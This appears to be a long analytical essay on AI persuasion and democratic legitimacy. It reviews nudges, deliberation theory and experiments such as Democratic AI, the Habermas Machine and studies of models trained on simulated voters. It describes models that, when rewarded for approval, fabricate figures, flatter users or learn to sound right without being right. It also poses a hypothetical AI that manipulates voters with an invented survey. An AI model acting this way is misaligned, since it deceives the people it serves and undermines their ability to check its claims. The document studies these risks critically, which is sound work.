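Chris Anderson and Elena Pro, of the London School of Economics, examine influence that need not involve a manipulator. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) summarises their article in *Perspectives on Politics*. They begin with decades of research showing that citizens struggle with political information, rely on mental shortcuts and face barriers to taking part. AI tools seem well suited to help with these problems, but they also interpret information, put people's views into words and affect which views others see. A citizen may find it easier to take part while her judgement becomes less independent. Or AI may help her work out what she wants while limiting her ability to act on it effectively. Anderson and Pro call this tension the autonomy paradox. Because the same system can either support citizens' judgement or substitute for it, depending on the political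 task and how people use it, they propose a framework for identifying which it is doing.

A resident might ask an AI for the traffic figures, decide that she opposes the charge and write to the council herself, or she might ask the AI to write the letter and sign whatever it produces. According to ERR's *LSE uuring*, an Estonian news report on the article, a letter written by the AI reflects its training data and design choices as well as the citizen's own thoughts, and often even she cannot tell which is which. Pro says that this changes what it means for a democratic institution to represent the will of the people. LSE says the deeper problem, which it distinguishes from manipulation, is that people lose the ability to know whether a political opinion is their own.

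Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues found that AI systems can push policy positions in a small way when they edit people's writing. They had language models from several providers turn human-written texts on contested topics into better social media posts. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, the models changed the direction of the messages even when told to keep the original meaning. Different models tended to push the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. In simulations based on real networks from X and Facebook, these small changes gradually shifted opinion. The evidence that models change the messages is firmer than the evidence that this shifts opinion, because the simulations rest on assumptions about how much posts influence the people who read them.

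Nobody's political opinions are wholly their own, because people get their views from parents, newspapers and colleagues. Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called autonomy without any outside influence "a philosophical fantasy". We therefore can't tell whether an opinion is someone's own from where it came from. If a resident uses AI to write a letter, a better test is whether she would still sign it after seeing what the AI had changed and why. She could pass that test even if she barely wrote the letter. The newer worry is that one popular writing tool can tilt a million letters the same way, whereas colleagues pull a person's opinions in various directions.

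### Nudges that nobody can explain

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, propose a limit on it in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They adopt the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which a government should not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. They argue that a government owes its citizens respect and should not use methods it could not defend to them, however good the results, because doing so treats them as things to manage.

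The principle requires only that the mayor be able to say publicly what the city is doing, not that the city print a warning on every leaflet. Many nudges meet this requirement easily. For example, if she announces that the city enrols every commuter in the bus pass scheme and that anyone can opt out, the nudge probably works about as well as before.

Now suppose the city's AI tries thousands of versions of the enrolment letter and finds one that keeps 80 per cent of commuters in the scheme, compared with 60 per cent for the letter the staff wrote. Nobody knows why it works, so the mayor can defend the aim and the result but can't explain how the letter persuades people to stay.

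Whether the letter manipulates people depends on how it works. It may work because it is clearer about the fares, or because tired readers overlook the opt-out box. An official who cannot tell which is true cannot honestly assure residents that the letter does not trick them. She might compare the letter to a medicine that doctors prescribed before they understood it, but patients know they are taking the medicine, and how it acts on their bodies does not affect whether they agreed to take it.

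The city can get some evidence of whether the letter is manipulative without a theory of how it works. According to the encyclopedia entry, Alan Strudler has suggested that an influence is manipulative if it succeeds only because the person is unaware of the chain of events behind it. So the city could send some commuters the same letter with a note pointing to the opt-out box and explaining that it chose this design because more people stay enrolled. If 78 per cent still stay, the letter hardly depends on their ignorance, but if the figure falls to 60 per cent, its whole advantage depended on it. The test is imperfect because some people will not read the note, but a letter that passes seems defensible in public even if nobody knows why it works.

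Nudges that adapt to each person, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung called hypernudges in 2017, are harder to defend. An ordinary nudge, such as fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, is the same for everyone and stays where it is. A hypernudge uses data about a person to arrange what she sees, then adjusts it based on her responses and everyone else's. The enrolment letter might become a phone app that waits until after 11 at night to ask one commuter, because its data show that she agrees to almost anything then.

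If the app can vary ten features of its screen, with four settings for each, it has 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible screens, which may be more than the city has residents. Neighbours cannot compare what they saw, and by the time a journalist asks, the screen has changed. The mayor can defend only the rule that selects the screens. She could easily say in public that the app shows people the bus routes nearest their homes. But an app that simply maximizes enrolment shows each person whatever makes them most likely to agree, and she would find that much harder to say.

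The same difficulty arises when an AI tailors its arguments. It might tell drivers that the charge will barely affect their routine and tell cyclists that the charge will empty the roads, but the mayor could not say both at one public meeting. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy that would rule this out, because they forbid persuaders to appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. An AI may be unable to meet these conditions, since it is doubtful that it accepts reasons or has emotions. The mayor can meet them on its behalf by letting it use only arguments she accepts.

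### Reasoning with something that cannot be persuaded

A resident who voted against a charge will still have to pay it if it passes, and deliberative democrats try to explain why she should. Joshua Cohen, in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), holds that decisions are legitimate when they could be the object of free and reasoned agreement among equals. The same test might be applied to decisions that an AI system has argued for.

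1. A decision binds the citizens who oppose it only if they could exchange reasons about it as equals.
2. In an exchange of reasons, each side must be open to changing its position in response to the other.
3. An AI whose job is to get the charge adopted is not open in this way.
4. So the support it wins in conversation does not help to make the charge binding.

Suppose a resident tells the AI that her mother needs dialysis inside the zone three mornings a week. A councillor who heard this might change their mind about the charge or insist on an exemption. The AI might agree at once that the charge is unfair to her mother, since language models often give in to the person they are talking to, but the proposal before the council stays the same. If the AI learns from its conversations, the resident's objection will only help it defend the charge more persuasively to the next carer.

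Press officers and leaflets are largely closed to persuasion too, and nobody thinks that leaflets make laws illegitimate. This is a good objection to the claim that every participant must be open to persuasion, but deliberative democrats can make the weaker claim that objections must at some point reach people who can act on them. Press officers do little damage because they answer to a politician and because citizens mostly talk to one another. If residents mostly discussed the charge with an AI, they would be giving their reasons to something that cannot amend the charge and will never have to pay it. As a remedy, the city could require the AI to pass objections to the council in the residents' own words, which might get the dialysis patient her exemption.

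In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl defend the idea that citizens of a democracy are authors of their political affairs. Sceptics object that a voter has only a say in a collective choice and does not control it. Lovett and Zuehl answer that authorship can be joint. Two people can write a book together even if neither controls every page. Joint authorship probably does not require citizens to draft anything, since legislators vote on texts that their staff wrote. But it is hard to regard residents as joint authors of the charge if they agreed to it because of a survey that never took place.

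Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) allow that AI agents can help democracy as well as harm it, but argue that citizens cannot outsource agenda-setting, the forming of the public will or the definitive choice without undermining what makes these things worthwhile. A city that reserves the final vote for humans still fails to meet that standard if the AI selected the options on the agenda and then shaped what residents thought of them.

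John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) concerns government by algorithm, whether or not the algorithm persuades anyone. Danaher argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand and take part in them. Algorithms that nobody can understand limit both understanding and participation, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even if they produce better results. He doubts that people can resist such systems or fully accommodate themselves to them.

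An AI that also explains its own policy could reduce this threat or hide it. If residents can ask it questions at any hour, they might come to understand a price that changes by the minute better than they understand their income tax, or they might only feel that they understand it. The city could test this by asking them to predict something the AI has not explained, such as how the price will change on a wet Monday when a bridge is closed.

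Residents could fully understand the charge and still leave a moral decision to a machine. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* argues that representative government has accustomed citizens to leaving complex questions to specialists. This is sensible for brain surgery, but it prepares them to give up their judgement on moral questions too. The charge raises a moral question as well as a traffic one, because it would push some cars onto the ring road, and someone has to decide how much dirtier air on one street is acceptable in exchange for cleaner air on another. The AI's recommendation already assumes an answer. AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* warns that the preferences of AI models may also enter legislation through officials who use chatbots, which could happen without the public ever talking to one.

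### The case for letting AI argue

Critics who make these arguments mostly compare AI with an ideal, and AI's defenders can fairly ask them to compare it with politics as it is. Mayors already choose favorable figures to publish. Opponents of road charges look for a florist who fears bankruptcy but not for a child with asthma who might benefit from cleaner air, and lobbyists write speeches for legislators. If selective persuasion alone made laws illegitimate, few would be legitimate. Critics therefore have to show that AI makes matters worse.

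Good policies can also fail because nobody explains them. Suppose the city would return the revenue from the charge equally, at $20 a week per household, and most households drive into the centre no more than twice a week during charging hours. A household that drives in twice would pay $16 and end up $4 better off. Most people would not work this out from a 90-page consultation document, so they would vote the charge down. They would have had their say, but rejecting a policy they would have wanted if they had understood it is a poor example of autonomy. An AI that asked each household how often it drives in and calculated how much it would gain or lose would give people a reason they could check.

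Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, thinks AI could shift power towards citizens because it spreads knowledge cheaply and relatively equally. A citizen's AI agent could check whether the evidence supports a politician's claim and compare the claim with the politician's earlier statements. Such checks now take time and expertise. If they became easy, politicians would gain less from bad arguments. Page offers this as a possibility, and also describes a bad scenario that resembles George Orwell's *1984*.

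AI could also extend the reach of the forums that deliberative democrats favour. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes how some deliberative democrats put their hopes in mini-publics, groups of randomly recruited citizens who reason about an issue together. Everyone else still has to decide what to make of the group's conclusion, and an AI could explain the group's reasons to them and answer their questions.

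These fears may be exaggerated. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, predicts that most people will continue to see little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. It expects larger effects from state control over AI development, and from AI making it easier for groups with few resources to produce material and monitor events. For example, a tenants' association without a press office could answer the mayor's campaign with a costed alternative. If lasting persuasion remains this difficult, AI probably can't durably improve the public's understanding either.

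The encyclopedia entry notes that people can dismiss the choices of others, especially those outside the elite, by claiming that manipulation undermined their autonomy. Officials who lose a vote may be tempted to say that an AI misled the voters, and then do what they had planned anyway.

These arguments make a strong case for AI that explains policies, but a weaker one for AI that tries to win people over, because the household sum helps residents only if the AI also shows it to those who would lose money. The comparison with existing campaigns is also less reassuring when the AI argues in private, because opponents can read and answer a one-sided leaflet but not a hundred thousand conversations they never hear.

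### A good policy that only manipulation would pass

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* imagines a ballot measure that passes with the help of AI, setting off a constitutional crisis and violent protests. The disaster makes the method easy to condemn. Suppose instead that a city holds a referendum on a charge that would prevent ten deaths a year and leave most households better off. The AI has campaigned honestly and done the calculations for anyone who asked, but support has stayed at 46 per cent. The AI could raise it to 53 per cent, but only by citing an invented survey of voters' neighbours.

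The autonomy argument implies that the lie would wrong the residents, but it does not settle whether that wrong outweighs ten lives a year. Manipulation is harder to justify here than in the interrogator's case, because the terrorist has no right to keep the bomb's location secret, while residents have a right to decide about the charge, even badly. The city also has time to run a six-month trial of the charge and ask again, whereas the bomb is about to explode. Noggle's account gives a less certain answer. If residents would vote no only because they misunderstand the charge, the lie gives them one mistaken belief but prevents a mistaken vote, and it is not obvious why a theory based on the badness of mistakes should forbid that.

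The publicity principle forbids the lie, because the mayor cannot admit before the vote that the survey was invented without losing the extra seven points. She might plan to confess in five years, when residents have come to like the charge, and they might forgive her, but she still could not have defended the lie when she used it. If photographs of diseased lungs could win the same seven points, the principle would probably allow them, because she could defend their use openly, even if they did little to help residents understand the charge.

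For deliberative democrats, the lie defeats the purpose of holding a vote. Residents who voted no can accept losing to arguments they had a chance to answer, including bad ones, but they had no chance to answer a survey that did not exist. They may still have reason to pay a charge that saves lives, but the 53 per cent majority gives them no additional reason to pay it.

Someone who thinks a government's authority rests on good results could reply that saving lives is reason enough. But then the mayor did not need a referendum, and if the law allowed it, she could have imposed the charge without lying. Lying to win the vote made sense only if she needed residents to appear to consent.

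Even judged by results, a practice of lying for good policies looks worse than this single lie. The example stipulates that the charge is good, but a real city would have only the AI's and the mayor's forecasts, and the vote is one of the checks on those forecasts. Suppose the AI is right about nine in ten of the proposals it is confident in. If it manipulates voters to support all of them, the bad one passes as easily as the others, because the AI has also manipulated the residents who might have stopped it.

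## Training experiments on systems rewarded for winning approval

An AI can manipulate voters only through what it controls. If the city's AI could change only the congestion charge, it would have to win votes by offering a charge that people liked better, but if it could change only the case for the charge, it would have to win them by persuasion. Researchers have trained systems to win approval in each of these ways, and in a middle case where the system drafts a statement on behalf of the people who then judge it.

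### Winning votes with a better rule

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained an AI at DeepMind to design a rule for sharing out money, and rewarded it for the votes the rule won.

The rule governs a ten-round game for four people. In each round every player receives coins and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee then divides it among the players. One player receives 10 coins a round. The other three receive the same amount as each other, which may be as little as 2. At the end the players' winnings turn into real money.

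Each coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins. If the referee splits the fund equally, the player who gave the coin gets back only 0.4. Everyone would be better off if everyone contributed, but each player does even better by keeping her own coins and sharing what the others contribute. When real people played under this rule, their contributions fell over time.

Koster and colleagues compared equal shares with two rules that correspond to positions in political philosophy. A libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the coins they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they put in, so a poor player who gives everything receives more than a rich one who gives half. The table shows a round in which the richer player gives 5 of her 10 coins and each poorer player gives both of his, which makes a fund of 17.6 coins.

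| Rule | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player puts in 5 coins and loses half of them. In the experiment, poorer players quickly learned to contribute under this rule but richer players' contributions stayed flat, which left less to share. So a designer who wants votes has to please the three poorer players without discouraging the one who has most of the money from contributing.

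An AI that learns by trial and error needs far more elections than anyone could hold with real people. Koster and colleagues therefore recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. The AI tested its rule on these simulated players and adjusted it to win more of their votes. The researchers then tested the resulting rule on new people, used the new data to make the simulated players more realistic, and repeated the process.

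The AI arrived at a rule that was broadly liberal egalitarian but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. To test it, the researchers had people play ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, then vote on which to use in a final round. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against equal shares, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games it won only 47.4 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, a shortfall below half that could easily be due to chance.

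The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to act as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In games where the poorer players received 4 coins each, 63.3 per cent of new players preferred the AI to the human referees, who tended to give poor players too little for generous contributions. The AI had trained on much more data, so the result does not show that it had a better sense of fairness than people.

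Koster and colleagues trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. When incomes were unequal, it paid out mostly to the three poorer players, who had three of the four votes. This failed with real people because the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone lost, including the poorer players. Overall, 57.2 per cent preferred the rule that the first AI had learned from imitations of real players. A minority with no money to withhold would lack the richer player's protection, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They suggest changing what the AI optimises to prevent this, much as laws protect minorities from elected governments.

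The AI had no opportunity to argue for its rule. Players knew the two referees only as "A" and "B", each with a colour and a symbol, and before voting they saw what they earned under both. They also had no reason to vote tactically, because each referee's chance of being used in the final round equalled its share of the vote. The votes are therefore good evidence that people liked the rule after a few minutes of playing under it. The presentation wasn't perfectly neutral, though, because the screen showed each referee's decision as a change to an equal split. This made the equal-shares referee appear to do nothing, which may have lost it some votes.

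The city could come closest to this experiment by running two charges for six months each and then holding a vote. The AI's rule would pass the publicity test more easily than the unexplained enrolment letter, since it doesn't depend on earlier rounds and the researchers could draw it as a simple chart. But the game took only 20 to 30 minutes. A charge might please drivers for six months and force the shops on the ring road to close after three years, and an AI rewarded for votes at the end of the trial would not be penalized for those closures.

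### Winning endorsement with a better statement

Several of the same researchers later trained a system that produces words instead of rules. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It acts as a mediator, talking to each person privately and then proposing a statement for the whole group to accept.

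Suppose five residents use it to discuss the congestion charge. Each spends five minutes writing down her opinion. A language model reads the five opinions and drafts several possible group statements. A second model, the reward model, predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on her opinion. The system then holds a simulated election among the drafts, using a voting method that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The residents then rank the leading drafts themselves. They write criticisms of the winner, the system produces revised statements in the same way, and the residents vote again.

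Both models learned from human approval. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward model trained on participants' rankings, and the drafting model on statements they had rated highly. The paper also reports that the simulated election raised endorsement the most when the researchers tested the parts of the system separately. So the machine's success seems to come more from choosing among drafts by predicted approval than from drafting well.

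Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with professionals.

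The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the amateurs' statements, and length affected how people ranked and rated them. People still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly the two sets summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority view. This is some evidence that the machine did not win by misrepresenting people.

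The system was trained only to win endorsement, but people's opinions also moved. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side of an issue and the share on the other, so a group that splits four to one has a gap of 60 points. This gap grew by about 8 points on average after the discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediated statement probably caused the increase. The AI may not have been essential, since opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

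One worry about manipulation is that the machine simply pulled people towards the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested this by placing each opinion and each statement on a numerical scale between the two sides of the issue. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 29 per cent in the initial statements and 36 per cent in the statements revised after criticism. In a separate experiment, people preferred revised statements that took account of their criticisms to statements from a version of the machine that had not been given the criticisms. An AI campaigning for the charge could only have answered participants' objections, but this machine changed its text in response to them.

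The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. On five of its nine questions, opinion tended to shift in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

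The groups' opinions may have shifted in a common direction because the better arguments won, or because the model was slanted. If slanted statements caused the shift, groups whose statements leaned further to one side should have moved further toward that side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two, but the estimate was in the predicted direction, and a somewhat larger study might have found an effect. Their test also recorded only which side of the group's middle opinion each statement fell on, so it could miss a statement that sat exactly in the middle but still steered people by giving one side the best example.

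### Endorsement through vague wording

A system rewarded for endorsement can sometimes win it by leaving out what people disagree about. Imagine that the five residents choose among three statements:

- A: "The council should introduce the $8 charge."
- B: "The council should reject the charge."
- C: "The council should cut traffic in a way that is fair to people who need to drive."

Two residents support the charge and rank the statements A, C, B. Two oppose it and rank them B, C, A. The fifth is undecided and ranks them C, A, B. C beats both A and B in direct contests, each by three votes to two. C wins fairly and is acceptable to everyone, but the council still doesn't know whether to introduce the charge.

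Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, describes a similar danger in AI summaries of public consultations. In his hypothetical example, people disagree about whether to put rural clinics or city hospitals first, and the AI reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". With 15,000 responses in three languages, neither the participants nor the organisers could easily discover the mistake. Weinberg is writing about summarising tools in general. The Habermas Machine has the advantage that five people read the statement and can complain, but they would have less reason to complain about C because each can read it as supporting her own side.

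Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's view of deliberation, because he did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. It also reports Palomo Hernández's point that the choice of target, training data and voting method each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The residents in the Habermas Machine's groups never spoke to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, accepts the experiment's statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation.

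Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record a disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. This is a reasonable defence of what the machine could do, but researchers can't tell from a high endorsement score whether a statement describes a disagreement or hides it. They could find out by asking participants what the statement they endorsed implies for a particular decision. If supporters of the charge say that statement C permits it and opponents say that C rules it out, the two groups have endorsed the same wording without agreeing on what it means.

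Much of the selection also happens before anyone votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers people's preferences instead of asking for them, and that people rank only the four leading statements. If the reward model wrongly predicts the preferences of a resident who writes in unusual English, it may discard the statement she would have liked best, and she will never know it existed. The council with no parking levy on its agenda was in a similar position.

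Another approach is to choose several statements instead of a single winner. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents people's opinions proportionally. Such a set would give the council a less tidy but more useful answer. If two of the five residents oppose the charge, the set would have to include their view, and a vague compromise could no longer replace all the other statements.

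Approval of a process is also a poor guide to its effects. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups allocated money to charity while a language model guided the conversation. The model did not significantly change how much they agreed, yet participants consistently preferred having it. The paper warns that such a facilitator can still influence what a group decides when the level of agreement stays the same. For example, group members could agree as much as before but favor a different charity.

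### Winning votes with a better message

Unlike the Habermas Machine, the language models trained in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) promoted a candidate or policy, and their audience was simulated rather than human. The paper used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about 8 billion adjustable parameters and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and retrain it.

In the election task, a model read the biography of a candidate for the US Congress and wrote a one-paragraph speech. It was instructed to stay faithful to the biography while making the speech as compelling as possible. Twenty simulated voters then compared two speeches and chose a candidate. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all twenty voters, using short character descriptions. El and Zou print two examples, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

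They trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two speeches about the same candidate, along with its reasoning for each, and the voters choose between them. The researchers discard the loser and adjust the model to make the winning speech and its reasoning more probable. In symbols, training reduces

L = −log P(winning speech | biography)

averaged over all the candidates. The loss L is large when the model considers the winning speech unlikely and falls as that speech becomes more probable. This method treats the winning speech as good from beginning to end, even if voters liked only one sentence of it.

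The other method, text feedback, also uses the voters' comments. Each simulated voter comments on both speeches before choosing one. The model trains on the winning speech as before, but also learns to predict all twenty comments, each of which adds −log P(comment | both speeches) to the loss. If a voter writes that she liked the line about family and found the rest cold, the model can learn which part of the speech appealed to her.

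El and Zou compared each trained model with its original version on candidates not used in training. They used a second AI, GPT-4o, to check the speeches for populist language and what they call disinformation.

| Model and training | Vote share against the original | Speeches flagged for disinformation | Speeches flagged for populism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
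| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share coincided with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but these figures come from different models. Llama gained 4.9 points when trained with text feedback. Qwen gained 2.4 points when trained with rejection fine-tuning, and its disinformation rate rose from 5.70 to 6.97 per cent. That is a relative increase of 22.3 per cent, or about 13 more flagged speeches in every thousand.

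"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the checker looked for, which was any number or quantitative claim not in the model's instructions. A speech that turned "his wife and two children" into "a family of four" might count, even though the phrase is accurate. A speech claiming that the candidate had always opposed a tax he once voted for would not, because it contains no number. Human reviewers agreed with 18 of the 20 verdicts they checked on this question, but that only confirms that the checker could apply the definition.

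The checker was not very consistent either. El and Zou ran it three times and averaged the results. One run flagged 5.66 per cent of the original Llama's speeches, which is more than the 5.47 per cent flagged in one run after Llama was trained with text feedback. The averages still rose for both models under both methods, so the increase is probably real for this audience, but its size is uncertain.

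Invented numbers also cannot have won most of the extra votes, so the models mostly learned to write speeches that the simulated voters preferred for other reasons. If each of Qwen's 13 additional flagged speeches per thousand would have won half the votes without the invented number and won every vote with it, the model's overall vote share would rise by about 0.6 of a point, a quarter of the 2.4 points it gained. Under the same generous assumption, invented numbers account for less than a seventh of the gain for Llama with text feedback.

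El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models gained more votes from this audience, but their average rate of invented numbers did not change. Qwen with rejection fine-tuning gained 4 points of vote share while its rate of invented numbers fell by 12 per cent in relative terms. So winning more votes does not always come with more fabrication, even in simulation. Populist language, which the checker identified by phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", increased with both audiences. El and Zou treat this language as a warning sign but accept that populism can reflect what the public really feels.

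The experiments also covered sales pitches and social media posts, with mixed results. Qwen's posts about news stories contained invented numbers 1.66 per cent of the time before training and 4.79 per cent after text feedback, the largest rise in the study. Llama's rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent under the same training, even though its posts became more popular.

### Simulated voters and real ones

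Real people judged only the sales pitches. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, covering 49 products, and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. One was written by the original Llama and the other by the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, close to the rate predicted using simulated customers. The statistical test treated all 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

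The test shows that training on simulated customers can produce descriptions that real customers like. The checker flagged 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama's sales pitches for misrepresentation, so at that rate about one of the 49 descriptions would be misleading, which is too few to show whether customers liked misleading descriptions. The test also doesn't show that real voters would respond like the simulated ones. Unlike many voters, a shopper choosing a watch case based on two paragraphs has no party loyalty and has probably not heard a rival's reply.

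Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gives a reason to be careful with simulated citizens. Shao replaced each person in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle with an AI agent that started from the same answer. The agents reached full agreement much more often than the people had. The gap was between 34 and 44 percentage points in the comparisons that corrected for differences in scoring and participation. About a fifth of the humans never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. Agreement among the agents also did not track whether they had the right answer.

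A logic puzzle differs from an election, but a city that tested its arguments on simulated residents could make the same mistake. The simulated residents would be more talkative and agreeable than the real public, in which many people say nothing and some never change their minds. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for people who lack the time. This would make such errors more serious, because the simulated residents would then be taking part in the discussion.

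A system trained on a simulated audience may also learn the preferences of the model simulating that audience. El and Zou raise the possibility that their simulated audience preferred messages in its own style, and they did not use real voters to correct the simulation. Koster and colleagues partly addressed such problems by repeatedly returning to real players and correcting their simulation.

OpenAI's safety system could block attempts to repeat the election experiment on the company's models. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, the system rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. This restriction does not apply to open-weight models, which they used for the main experiment.

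### When people approve answers they cannot check

Real people might teach a model to be more honest than simulated ones do. El and Zou suggest that human users could draw on outside knowledge and punish fabricated claims. For example, a resident who drives on the ring road every day would know that traffic there had not fallen. El and Zou's simulated voters compared two speeches, and the published instructions did not ask them to check either one against the candidate's biography.

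She would be less useful as a judge of a forecast. Suppose the city trains its AI on residents' approval of its answers about the charge. Of 100 answers, 60 are correct and 40 are wrong. Residents approve 55 of the correct answers and 15 of the wrong ones, 70 in all. After training, they approve 85. More of the answers may now be correct. But it is also possible that 60 are still correct, and that residents now approve 58 of those and 27 of the wrong ones. In that case, the AI has learned to sound right while learning almost nothing about traffic, and the share of wrong answers that residents approve has risen from 38 to 68 per cent.

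The approval score is 85 in both cases. To tell them apart, the city would need to use questions whose correct answers it already knew and withhold those answers from the residents doing the judging. It should also vary how long residents have to check, because they may miss an error in a two-minute reading but catch it after an hour with the traffic data.

The experiments on votes and group statements were not designed to make this comparison. El and Zou measured approval and counted unsupported numbers, but did not test whether voters who approved a speech formed false beliefs. The Habermas Machine did learn from real people's approval, but whether Britain should lower its voting age has no correct answer, and the machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. In Democratic AI, by contrast, players could count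 their coins, so a rule that only appeared generous would soon have lost their votes. The danger is therefore greatest where people must approve something before they can see its effects. Experiments with human listeners have also found that training an AI to persuade can make it less accurate.

Officials usually vote on a policy proposal before anyone can check its predicted effects. For example, city councillors might vote on a traffic forecast a year or more before the figures that could confirm it arrive. If the city rewarded its AI for winning approval on the day of the vote, those figures would come too late to affect the reward.

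### A choice between a better charge and a better speech

A Proposer can win votes by improving its policy or its argument, but none of these experiments gave a system both options. The referee in the investment game could not argue for its policy, and the speechwriter could not change the candidate. The experiments therefore cannot show which option an AI would choose if only votes mattered.

The resources used in two experiments suggest that it might often be easier to train a system to win approval through its wording than through the policy it proposes. Koster and colleagues needed about 4,000 sets of pilot data from players to train their rule. El and Zou report that training a model on one task took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, not counting the simulated elections. The comparison favors El and Zou's method because simulated voters who have not been checked against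 people will always take less effort to use than real players. A city short of time might also use simulated voters without checking them.

All three designs also lack features of real campaigns, in which an opponent would point out an invented number and residents would compare what they had heard. The Habermas Machine's participants gave their opinions immediately before and after their sessions, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. They also knew their statements would not become law. Someone with a business inside the zone might exaggerate her objections if she thought the machine's statement would decide the charge.

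Researchers could adapt the investment game to give the AI referee the choice it lacked, between improving its rule and improving its case for the rule. They could let it write a short message to the players about its rule, reward it for votes as before, and give a rival referee the same opportunity. Some groups would vote after playing under both rules, and others would vote on the messages alone and play afterwards. If training with the second set of groups made the AI's messages more popular but did not raise players' earnings, the AI would have found it easier to improve its message than its rule. False promises should work less well on players who already know what they earned under each rule. Residents who vote on a congestion charge usually lack that experience, because few cities let them try one first.

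## Controlled experiments on how far AI changes views on policy

Residents who vote on a charge before living with it have to rely on what others tell them, and much of that may come from an AI. Several large experiments have measured how far an AI can change the views of people in that position. In most of them, each participant rates their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, has a short text conversation and rates it again. The researchers compare the ratings with those of a control group that chatted about something unrelated, and report the difference in percentage points (pp). An effect of 10 pp means that average agreement ended 10 points higher than it otherwise would have, not that one voter in ten changed sides.

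### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people who had proven skill at persuasion. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting any data, in which the persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, each conversation concerned one of ten UK policy stances. The platform paired each participant at random with a human or an AI and did not say which. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers used six models across the experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and for policy views they told each one to persuade by providing information.

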